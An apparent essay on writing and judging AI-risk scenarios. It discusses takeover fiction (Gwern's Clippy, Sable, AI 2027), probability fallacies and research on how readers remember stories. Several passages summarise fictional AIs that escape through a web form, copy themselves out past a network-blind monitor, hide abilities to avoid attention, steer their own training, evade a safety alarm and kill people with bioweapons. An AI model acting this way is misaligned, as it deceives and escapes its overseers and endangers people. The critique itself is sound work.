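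This takes little effort, and it catches gaps that a writer working alone no longer sees. But complaints can also subside because the reviewers are tired or share the writer's assumptions. The project aims to reduce bias by filling out the range of plausible futures, yet it has no systematic way of choosing which ones to write, so even a large collection could miss a central part of that range. Its ratings also call for caution. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* combines realism, useful intuitions and ease of reading into one recommendation score, so a pleasant but silly story could outscore a dull but careful one. It describes the scores as very rough and probably inconsistent.

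Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) tells a story of very fast takeoff under a strict rule that it use only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger. A researcher starts an experiment and goes out for the night. While he is away, the model happens on a better design and begins to understand that it is an agent in a world. It reads a web page about an evil AI called Clippy, notices the resemblance to its own situation, and starts asking what Clippy would do. It escapes through a badly coded web form, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and then infects about a billion devices. The headings run from "1 Second" through a minute, an hour and a day to "1 Week". Gwern tells that week day by day, which gives the most space to the period when somebody might still have stopped the model.

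The rule makes the story hard to dismiss as magic, and many links to research support the individual steps. Gwern also gives the AI a reason to hurry. Clippy can't tell whether anyone has noticed its escape, so it decides that lying low is riskier than acting quickly.

Gwern gave up clarity, even for experts. In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a reader who knew most of the ideas said they had reread the first few sections several times and still couldn't work out how the AI was built. Another called the links a Gish gallop, meaning a flood of weak arguments that nobody has time to answer. A third gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that the story cites to support the claim that a network can learn to search through future moves internally. MuZero's designers programmed its search by hand. The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the network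 learns to predict the results of that search, so it might learn to do some searching of its own. That is true, but the link then shows only that it is possible for a network to learn this kind of search.

The "Gish gallop" complaint is unfair, because the story's links support successive steps of one argument, whereas a Gish gallop piles up unrelated arguments. It does suggest a sensible test, which Rob Bensinger described in the same thread. The reader follows the first three references and reports whether the step still looks plausible, which a commissioner can do in an afternoon. Gwern's site now shows the story without annotations first and puts the annotated version at the end, much as the *AI 2027* team moved its supporting work into supplements.

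### Shortening Sable

Writers often have to shorten a long story, and one adaptation of the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unusually well documented. In the book, the company Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, which secretly works against it and later causes a global pandemic. AI in Context adapted the story into a 40-minute video and published a list of the key changes, with quotations and page numbers from the book. It made each change for simplicity, similarity to current AI systems, or both.

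| In the book | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| Galvanic sets Sable a large suite of mathematics problems | simplicity |
| The pandemic comes in several waves | simplicity |
| Sable has a humanlike long-term memory | simplicity |
| Sable tampers with the smaller model Galvanic makes from it, and builds narrow versions of itself, including one for biomedicine | simplicity |
| Sable works better the more machines it runs on, like 200,000 brains sharing their memories | both |
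| It reasons in strings of 16,384 numbers instead of words | both |
| It solves problems in a way that makes its next round of training reinforce the thoughts it wants to keep | both |
| Its thinking drifts into a new language, so a safety alarm fails to go off | both |
| It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem, but holds back to avoid attention | both |
| It thinks more than a trillion of those strings of numbers in 16 hours, which would take a person some 14,000 years | similarity |

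The video's Sable reasons in tokens, the fragments of text that current language models use. It runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights directly. AI in Context wanted to show that a dangerous situation might require only more capable versions of existing technology, not a major breakthrough in design. The channel stresses that it isn't criticizing the book's realism.

If that is right, the exotic machinery was incidental, and removing it strengthens the warning because the warning then depends on fewer assumptions. Cutting parts of the plot, such as the extra waves of the pandemic, is also fairly safe, because the reader has already seen what the AI can do in the first wave.

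Changing a capability is riskier, because other parts of the plot may depend on it. In the book, nobody catches Sable partly because its thoughts have become too strange for the alarm to detect. If Sable reasoned in text, it would leave a record that people could read, so the story would need another explanation for why they don't stop it. Similarly, the Riemann hypothesis scene shows an AI deliberately hiding an ability, so a writer who cuts it should make sure that another scene shows this. Before removing anything, it helps to write down what would be left unexplained.

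Most existing experiments compare stories with essays or statistics. Comparing what the book's readers and the video's viewers later remember and believe would address the choice between short and long scenarios more directly, but it would not separate the effect of length from the effects of the medium and the changes in the table.

### Common faults

**A failure story can leave its decisive step vague.** Writers tend to give the most room to what they know best, which for AI risk is usually AI. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist who writes hard science fiction, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how a misaligned superintelligence could arise, then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh thinks the decisive question is whether, how and why such a system would kill nearly everyone. You can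 be sure that a much better chess player will beat you even if you don't know how. Kaveh argues that you can't be as sure in the physical world, because hauling materials takes time and a worldwide operation is hard to prepare in secret.

Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the passage in which most people die. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them quietly infect almost everyone, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store copies.

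The passage is specific about what happens, but it doesn't explain how the AI prepares a dozen weapons, and enough spray to trigger them, without anybody noticing. Vividness can hide a gap like this from the writer as well as the reader. Kaveh's point about hauling materials is weaker against this story, because the AIs build their robot economy in the open before they attack, but the criticism about secrecy still holds.

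Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts an earlier step in the story, in which rogue AI overthrows governments by military force. Steckler quotes a version by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which rogue agents gain control of an AI company and its future systems. Governments and militaries may by then depend fully on those systems, which makes it possible "to seize hard power". A lot has to happen between a government depending on an AI system and losing a war to it. Steckler warns that national security professionals are likely to dismiss dramatic takeover stories, so it would be wise to have one of them read the page of the draft that covers this step.

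Sometimes the gap is deliberate. Readers of *A Friendly Face* said it ended too quickly and never revealed what the AI wanted, and one couldn't see why its goals required people to die. The authors replied that they hadn't wanted to put readers off with details of what follows a takeover. Their hypothesis about the AI's motive was that almost any goal would lead it to turn the Earth into computing hardware, but they hadn't discussed this thoroughly enough to include it, so they hinted at it and added a link. Leaving out gore is reasonable, but a writer can state a motive in one calm sentence. If the team hadn't settled on a motive, admitting that would have been better than hinting at one.

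**The plot depends on everyone blundering.** A story has this fault if readers keep thinking of someone who could easily have intervened. In *A Friendly Face*, the managers ignore their safety team, the board refuses an emergency meeting, courts dismiss the lawsuits and regulators get nowhere. *A Friendly Face* acknowledges that it drastically simplifies these decisions for readability. It expects the real ones to be more nuanced, but doubts that the outcome would necessarily differ. That is honest, but readers have to take it on trust that a more nuanced version could end the same way.

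The story works better when its characters have reasons for what they do. The four-week deal is bad policy, but the reasons for it are understandable, and most readers will have seen a meeting go the same way. A competitor is about to launch, the safety team has found nothing, and management has put the burden on the team to prove danger, not on itself to prove safety.

Gwern answers the complaint directly in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* with a long list of things people shouldn't do, from plugging in a memory stick they found in a car park to setting nuclear passwords to "00000000". The passage ends, "People are supposed to do a lot of things. Doesn't mean they do." The list is funny and proves that blunders happen, but not that enough of them would happen in the same week.

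Another episode in the story is a better answer. A national laboratory has a very powerful AI, LevAIthan, which careful people have divided into weaker parts so that humans can audit all communication between them. LevAIthan detects Clippy and tells its overseers to push the big red button. They lack the authority to push it, so they follow procedure, run the analysis again and start checking it. Clippy destroys the machine while they check. Nobody in the laboratory acts foolishly, and LevAIthan is slow because of the same safeguard that makes it trustworthy.

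A writer can test a draft by replacing each mistake, one at a time, with what a competent person would do. If the ending no longer follows, the mistake is part of the core claim and the writer has to argue for it; otherwise, the mistake is incidental detail.

**Technical details can become outdated.** *A Friendly Face*, written in 2023, imagined a 2026 assistant that can write almost any program but isn't allowed to run one on its own initiative. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recalls that by 2025 coding agents were already automating software tasks that took hours. It also describes swarms of AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in 2026, reached the internet, coordinated to acquire resources and chose leaders. Those swarms look more like the many separate copies in the Sable video than the single vast mind in the book. Yudkowsky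 and Soares reply that their argument never rested on the story's details, but that reply works only if readers could tell which parts of the story the argument didn't depend on.

Other writers have tried to limit the damage. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025, less than eight months after publication, which links to newer forecasts and explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level general AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Gwern's story is set in "20XX" and counts time from the start of the experiment, so its dates can't become outdated, but nobody can check them either. Writers can also describe an ability by its effect on the plot, such as "the developers can't read its reasoning", and leave the mechanism to a supplement that is easy to revise.

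### Marking core claims and incidental details

All three faults are easier to find once the writer knows which elements the warning depends on. The marking takes about an hour for a page of story:

1. Write the core claim in one sentence.
2. List the passage's elements: names, dates, numbers, tools, abilities, decisions. Add anything it takes for granted.
3. Replace each element with a plausible alternative, or delete it. If the core claim still holds, mark the element as incidental.
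4. If the claim survives some replacements and not others, write down what the successful ones have in common. That common part is core, and the detail in the story is one example of it.
5. Look for elements that back each other up. A story may survive losing either one but not both.
6. Beside each core element, note the evidence for it, or write "assumption".

The extinction passage in *AI 2027* makes a good trial, because critics have already picked at it. Its core claim might read: "An AI with goals its developers did not intend gains both a reason and the means to kill nearly everyone, and nobody can stop it in time." Steps 2 to 5 then give something like this:

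| Element | Replacement | Does the core claim hold? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2030 | 2036 | yes | incidental |
| A dozen weapons | three, or thirty | yes | incidental |
| Biological weapons and a chemical spray | some other method | only if another method would work | incidental, but "at least one method works" is core |
| Infection that nobody notices | doctors notice in the first week | only if the AI is already too strong to resist | core, unless the next row is secure |
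| AI control of factories and drones, which the passage takes for granted | people can still switch them off | only if the attack is a complete surprise | core, unless the row above is secure |
| Death within hours | death within weeks | yes, if people still can't organise a response | incidental, but "too fast to respond" is core |
| Drones that hunt down survivors | survivors left alone in bunkers | yes for "nearly everyone", no for extinction | depends on which one the writer is claiming |
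| Robots that scan victims' brains | no scanning | yes | incidental |
| The AI's reason to kill, which comes from elsewhere in the story | an AI that ignores people | no | core |

The brain-scanning robots are perhaps the strangest thing in the passage, and a writer worried about distraction could cut them without weakening the argument.

Kaveh's complaint is partly right, as the row on biological weapons shows. A writer can fairly say that the method is only an example and that a superintelligence might find a better one, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because Kaveh doubts that any method would work. The writer should therefore give sceptics at least one method that an expert has assessed for how long it would take, what materials it would need and how likely it is to be detected. The expert's conclusions can go in a supplement, without any detail that would help somebody carry out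 the method.

Secrecy and control need the most work, since the warning fails if both fail. The story has the AIs build up control over several years while humans watch, whereas the passage covers the secret infection in part of a sentence. A writer with one more day would do better to work on how people lose the ability to switch the factories off than on the spray.

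## Deciding how much detail to include

Once a writer has marked the incidental details in a draft, the next decision is how many to keep. Each detail that could turn out false makes the whole story less likely to come true, yet a well-chosen detail often makes it feel more likely.

Adding an event to a scenario can never make the scenario more probable. This follows from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), which holds whether or not the two events are connected. Every future in which China steals an AI model and an arms race follows is also a future with an arms race, but an arms race could start for other reasons.

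### Poland and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested how well people follow the rule when they judge scenarios. They recruited 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. Both groups used a scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

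The table shows the geometric means (averages that are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are) for this pair and two others. Separate groups judged the two versions in each pair.

| Outcome | Cause added in the longer version | Who judged | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
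| American oil consumption falls 30% | oil prices rise dramatically | forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | an earthquake in California | students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The forecasters rated the longer story about Poland more than three times as probable as the shorter one, though adding events to a story can't make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for the oil story because a big drop in oil consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

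Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a Mr P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. That share was 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. A good failure story contains many motives that meet these conditions.

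In an essay about burdensome details, Yudkowsky advises being wary of every "and" in a forecast and adding up improbabilities instead of averaging them. A very likely detail raises the average probability of a story's steps, so the story feels sounder, but it still lowers the probability of the whole story. Averaging can't fully explain why added details make a story seem more likely, though. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a runner whose best mile was 4:06, 48% ranked "a fast second half and a mile under four minutes" above both of its parts, and an average can't be higher than all of its components.

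These experiments added one clause to one sentence. A detailed failure story has hundreds more clauses than a parable, and nobody knows whether the fiftieth added clause still makes the outcome seem more likely or just gives the reader something else to doubt.

### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, those asked only about a suspension of relations had no reason to exclude an invasion that nobody had mentioned. This answers the objection that they may have taken the statement to mean a suspension without an invasion, which would have been a natural reading if they had seen both.

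Several commenters on *Conjunction Fallacy* raised another objection, which using separate groups doesn't address. Forecasters may have read "an invasion and a suspension" as "a suspension, given an invasion", even without seeing the shorter version. Tversky and Kahneman checked this reading on a different problem. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, and their estimates for it averaged 45%. Another group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and averaged 59%. If the first group had been answering that question instead, the two averages should have been about equal. Tversky and Kahneman think the conditional figure raises the estimate without replacing it.

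They didn't run this check on the Polish question, but the forecasters' answers suggest the same conclusion. Few analysts in 1982 would have put the chance of relations breaking down after a Russian invasion of Poland below 1%.

Another possibility is that the longer version reminded forecasters of a danger they had overlooked, in which case their higher estimate was sensible and the other group's was too low. The experiment shows that at least one average was wrong, but it doesn't show which one. For a scenario writer, the best argument for detail is that it can remind readers of dangers they have overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of assessing probability.

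Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, object more broadly that people often don't take "probability" in its mathematical sense. They used Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, about an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda. Of 18 students in Munich, 15 ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The students then explained the word "probability" as if to somebody with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase was "possibility". When 20 other students estimated how many of 200 women fitted each description, none of them gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

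This explains less about the forecasters, who were choosing percentages. It matters a great deal for ordinary readers of scenarios, because they are rarely asked for one. They finish the story feeling that it is plausible, and they can easily report that feeling as a belief that it is probable.

A writer who wants to know what test readers believe should therefore ask for a count, such as "Out of 100 futures that start like this one, in how many does the AI escape?" In the heart-attack problem, asking for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage cut the share of students who broke the rule from 65% to 25%. The share fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

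### What ten steps and two details cost

Suppose a story's core claim depends on ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The writer then adds two incidental details, perhaps that the theft happens in the first half of the year and that a lawyer chairs the oversight committee. If each has a 50% chance whatever else happens, the exact story has a probability of 0.107 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is under 3%, while the core claim is still at 11%.

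A critic who includes the incidental details when multiplying probabilities is therefore attacking a claim the writer probably never meant to make. The same calculation would make an equally detailed story in which everything goes well look improbable too. Unnecessary core steps are a more serious problem. If the writer can make the argument work with eight steps instead of ten, the probability of the core claim rises to 0.8⁸, or about 17%. That is a good reason to remove exotic technology from a plot, as AI in Context did with Sable.

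The same kind of arithmetic can test Mark Xu's case for many small parables. Suppose nine parables describe nine independent routes to disaster, each with a 3% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%. That is more than twice the probability of the ten-step story, although each route is much less likely than that story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by building scenarios tend to judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways.

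The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption about the nine routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 3% each, and no two can both happen | 27% |
| 3% each, independent | 24% |
| 1% each, independent | 9% |
| 3% each, and they all happen or none does | 3% |

Xu's tales include no probabilities, so the 3% is only a placeholder. The routes are surely not independent either. "Steeper Curve" and "Hardware Convergence" both involve a sudden jump in ability that catches people unprepared, so whatever makes one likely probably makes the other likely too. If the routes were independent, each would need a probability of about 1.25% for their combined probability to match that of the 11% story.

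*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an outcome, then adds them up, will greatly overestimate the total. People rarely add the probabilities explicitly. Instead, they say that the case for something "is disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the overestimate implicit. Parables make this mistake easy, because a 100-word story is too short to show that its route has even a 1% chance.

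The arithmetic supports Xu's view on coverage if the small routes each add at least one per cent and don't overlap too much. A writer can't establish that within the parables, but could add a paragraph of evidence under each one.

### Splitting a danger into cases

Telling nine stories instead of one may make readers think disaster is more likely, even if they learn no new facts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people generally judge a possibility as more probable when its description lists particular cases. For example, they tend to rate death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes", though both descriptions cover the same deaths. Listing cases of the alternative makes the original possibility seem less likely. A set of nine disasters with no good outcomes therefore raises the reader's estimate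 of the risk, and whoever commissions the set could reasonably ask for some stories in which disaster is avoided.

The effect also depends on which examples the writer picks. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples did not change people's probability estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. Their explanation is that people already think of typical examples when they read the general description, and atypical ones can crowd those out. By that reasoning, a set of AI parables that opens with two agents vowing to destroy the universe could make the danger seem smaller. No one has reported testing this with AI stories.

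Attaching a number to each route creates another problem. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, then asked how likely people were to catch it, using a slider scored from 0 to 100.

- People who read about one kind of flea averaged 56.
- People who read about seven kinds, without separate probabilities, averaged 61.
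- People who read about seven kinds with a probability for each, such as 8%, averaged 48.

In another of Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments, one group read that a medicine gave 70% of people a headache. A second group read this too, and also that an additional 0.001% got a headache in a different way. The second group thought a headache was less likely, although the risk they read about was very slightly higher.

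Later experiments traced much of this effect to a minority of people who gave very low answers, apparently because they had averaged the small probabilities or missed the total. The effect disappeared when people first worked through a similar sum. So if a set of scenarios gives a probability for each route, the writer should put the combined probability and its calculation next to them. Routes with a negligible chance are better left out.

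### When multiplying makes a risk look too small

A reader who has learned the conjunction rule can easily misuse it. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after listing six stages Trump had to pass and giving each a 50% chance. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's reasoning, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

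Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people don't adjust enough for the earlier stages. Anyone estimating stage five has to assume that Trump has already got through the first four, which would make him a stronger candidate than Silver thought. People also forget that the outcome may not require every stage. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will push any estimate towards zero. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* adds that the trick may work particularly well on readers who know about the conjunction fallacy.

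The same dispute broke out over AI when a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger split the route to catastrophe into five stages:

1. Somebody builds superintelligent agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
3. More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
4. People don't shut the AI down after a near miss (40%).
5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

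Multiplying the blogger's estimates for each stage gives about 2.6%, which the blogger still considered an insane risk to run. The blogger expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and replied that each estimate already assumed the earlier stages had happened and that people can err in either direction.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, objected that saying an estimate assumes the earlier stages doesn't prove that it assumes them fully. For instance, if ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out harder than the blogger expected, so cleverer methods should look less promising too. Raising the third figure from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%. Harms also thinks the stages leave out other routes, such as gradual disempowerment.

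The method can exaggerate danger just as easily, because whichever outcome someone splits into stages tends to look improbable. Harms gives an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. If 99% seems a reasonable guess for surviving any one year, multiplying gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of doom.

Others defend the method. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them, as an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

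*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies a series of probability estimates, ranging from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. When a reader objected that falling running costs and growing chip production were strongly correlated, its authors agreed, and said their 46% for chip production already assumed success in the earlier steps and would otherwise have been much lower. That is the right kind of answer, but the very small result still depends on a series of difficult judgments about worlds the authors don't expect to see.

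Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if every stage is necessary, so "fallacy" is too strong a word for it. But the result is very sensitive to the estimate for each step. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%, and few people can tell an 80% step from a 90% one. A sensible check is to estimate the final outcome directly before breaking it into steps. If the direct estimate is 40% and the product is 11%, the writer should find out which step accounts for the gap rather than trust the smaller number just because it took more work.

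### Futures that are easy to picture

Writers also have to choose a story before they choose its details, and they tend to pick one that works as a story. Nick Bostrom calls this error good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overrate futures that make good plots. Humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor, would make a bad film, but it may be more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. Bostrom suggests giving more credence to boring possibilities, which might even raise estimates of the total risk. He supports this with argument rather than experiment, but it is a good reason for writers to be wary when a draft needs a villain or a last-minute chance to save the world.

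In some experiments, picturing an event made it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people tended to expect the result they had imagined. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found a limit to this effect when they asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who pictured obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

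Neither experiment tested whether reading about a danger works like imagining it. If it does, a writer can't assume that more description always makes the danger seem more likely. A long account of an AI takeover could even make it less believable if readers struggle to follow it.

The closest test on AI involved only 42 people, from a LessWrong channel on Telegram. About half of them first read a crisis scenario of some 120 words that cast them as the American president. In the scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China is about to give the AI control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend a strike. Of those who read it, 38% authorised the strike. All 42 participants estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next 100 years.

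| Event | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040. Each group had only about 20 people, all from one online community, so the result is only a reason to run a bigger experiment. The scenario was about conflict while the questions were about cooperation, so the result doesn't show that imagining a crisis makes that crisis seem more likely. The experiment also didn't test longer or shorter versions of the scenario.

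### What to keep, what to cut and where to write "for example"

A detail is worth including if the reader learns something from it, even though it makes the story less likely to come true. The most probable story would contain almost no detail, and nobody would learn anything from it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an economic forecast of inflation "between 6% and 9%" may be more useful than one of "between 3% and 12%", though it is more likely to be wrong. Similarly, *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of happening as written, but it conveys a danger of reckless experiments more clearly than a general warning does.

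Details that show how a mechanism works should stay, even when they are improbable or dull. These include the reason nobody notices, the resource the AI needs, and the motive of whoever could have stopped it. If a detail answers a sceptic who asks "how?" or "why didn't they just...?", the writer should keep it and find evidence for it. A parable may have room for only one such answer, which should be the one the moral depends on.

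The first details to cut are those that only make the scene feel real, especially causes and motives that the argument doesn't need. Such causes and motives are the most likely to make the scenario seem more probable without giving the reader any reason to think it is. Names and streets do less harm because few readers will take them as evidence, and a long story needs some of these details to be readable.

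"For example" belongs wherever the core claim needs something of a certain kind to happen but not this particular thing. Here is a passage from an imaginary draft:

> On 3 May 2031, a tired engineer named Marta leaves a session open at a data centre outside Oslo. The model uses it to copy itself to rented servers in Chile. Nobody notices for six weeks, because the monitoring software checks what the model writes but not what it sends over the network.

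A version that separates the claim from the illustration might read:

> The company's monitoring software checks what the model writes but not what it sends over the network. One night the model copies itself to computers outside the company's control, for example through a session an engineer left open. By the time anybody notices, the copy has earned enough money to rent more machines.

The revised version keeps the gap in the monitoring because it explains why nobody notices. It replaces the six weeks with a statement of what the delay has to achieve, which a critic can dispute. It leaves out Marta, Oslo, Chile and the date, although the writer might well want to keep Marta in a 10,000-word story.

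A writer can honestly use the phrase only if they could supply a second example. Here that is easy, since the model might also trick an employee or exploit a bug. If there were no other example, the open session would be core to the scenario and would need its own evidence.

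## Judging what readers will remember

Readers may remember the wrong details of a scenario a month later, even if the writer chose every detail well. Psychologists and economists have measured how well people remember stories, but nearly always compared with essays or statistics. Parables and detailed failure stories are both stories, so this research mostly helps a writer judge what makes either kind memorable.

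### Stories and essays

Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, pooled 150 comparisons from 37 articles. In each experiment, people read or heard stories and essays, then took a test of memory or understanding. On average, they scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on stories. If scores follow a bell curve, the average story reader scores higher than about 71% of essay readers.

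The comparisons come from 78 samples and 33,078 participants, but about three quarters of them took part in a single study of a reading comprehension test, which didn't measure memory.

| Experiments | Advantage of stories (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 37 |
| Memory tests | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.01 | 14 |
| Comprehension tests | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 | 29 |
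| Test straight after reading | 0.56 | 0.31 to 0.81 | 32 |
| Test after a delay | 0.53 | −0.31 to 1.36 | 4 |
| Content matched | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.27 | 8 |
| Difficulty matched | 0.57 | 0.13 to 1.02 | 15 |

The rows for delayed tests and for matched content matter most to a scenario writer. Readers will need the lesson long after they finish reading, and a story and an argument can be compared fairly only if they have the same content. In both rows the average advantage hardly changes, but the interval includes zero. There are too few such experiments to show that the advantage persists under these conditions.

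The results also vary widely. Mar and colleagues attribute 98% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance, but none of the features they checked reliably explained it. In some experiments, people remembered essays better. In one by De Beni and colleagues, people scored 76% on essays and 64% on stories. Mar and colleagues also found signs that journals favour memory studies in which stories do better, though they warn that the test for this can mislead when results vary so much. The two unpublished studies they obtained add to the suspicion, since all six comparisons in them favour essays.

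They attribute the average advantage partly to stories drawing on everyday knowledge. Readers can infer, for example, that a character feels hurt when her friends leave her out of a party. Clinton, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, pooled 19 studies of such inferences and found that readers drew them 0.36 standard deviations better from stories than from expository texts.

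If that explanation is right, only some parts of an AI scenario benefit from being told as a story. Readers can infer why the managers in *A Friendly Face* launch their product when a competitor is about to launch one. But they have no everyday experience of an AI that reasons in strings of 16,384 numbers, so for most of them that part of the Sable story is closer to an essay.

### What is left after a day

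In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, the economists Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% over a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%. Their 2022 working paper of the same title describes the experiments at length and gives a figure of 33% for stories.

Nearly 1,000 people completed the main experiment, which involved three imaginary products. Each product had some positive and some negative reviews, and participants guessed how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive. With no other information, the sensible answer was 50%. For one product they saw a statistic, such as 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews being positive. For another they read a single review, usually with six or seven sentences about the customer's experience. In one, a customer named Justin gets stale fish and a rude waiter, and decides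 never to go back. For the third product they got no further information. They gave their estimates immediately and again the next day from memory, and had a chance to win $30 if they were accurate.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief, same day | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift in belief, next day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Participants who recalled what kind of information they got and which way it pointed | 27% | 61% |

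The statistic had the larger effect at first but the smaller one a day later. A story can overtake a statistic in this way even when its initial effect is much smaller. Suppose a statistic about AI moves a reader's estimate of the risk by 10 points and a parable moves it by 6. At the published rates, 27% of the statistic's effect and 68% of the parable's remain after a day, leaving 2.7 points and about 4.1 points. A story therefore has the larger effect the next day if its initial effect is more than about 40% of the statistic's (0.27 ÷ 0.68). The experiment lasted only one day, so this calculation can't be extended to a month.

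Remembering a story longer doesn't make it better evidence. Justin is one customer and the statistic covers 13, yet a day later people gave more weight to him.

The scoring behind the recall figure was also more lenient than it looks. Participants counted as correct if they remembered that they had read a single review and that it was negative. By that standard, someone who remembered only that *AI 2027* was a story and ended badly would pass. About 45% of the people who read a story mentioned something from its content without prompting, but Graeber and colleagues did not test whether anyone had learned a mechanism.

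### Why similar stories blur together

Graeber and colleagues explain the gap by interference. When a question prompts someone to search their memory, similar memories compete with the one they need. A statistic about a restaurant is easily confused with a statistic about a bicycle, whereas Justin's stale fish resembles little else. In their model, the chance of retrieving the right memory in such a search is:

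1 ÷ (1 + the summed similarity of every other memory to the right one)

Each similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a reader has read nine parables and needs to recall one. If each of the other eight has a similarity of 0.1 to it, the chance of recalling it is 1 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.1), or 56%. If each has a similarity of 0.5, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 20%. These similarities are invented, and the calculation ignores the reader's other memories, but it shows how much a writer might reduce the chance of recall by making the parables alike.

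Several experiments support the account:

- Asking people to imagine a typical review, without giving them any new facts, raised recall from 33% to 43%.
- With only one product to remember, stories had almost no advantage over statistics. The advantage grew with three products and again with six.
- Recall of a story about a bar fell when the other stories resembled it.

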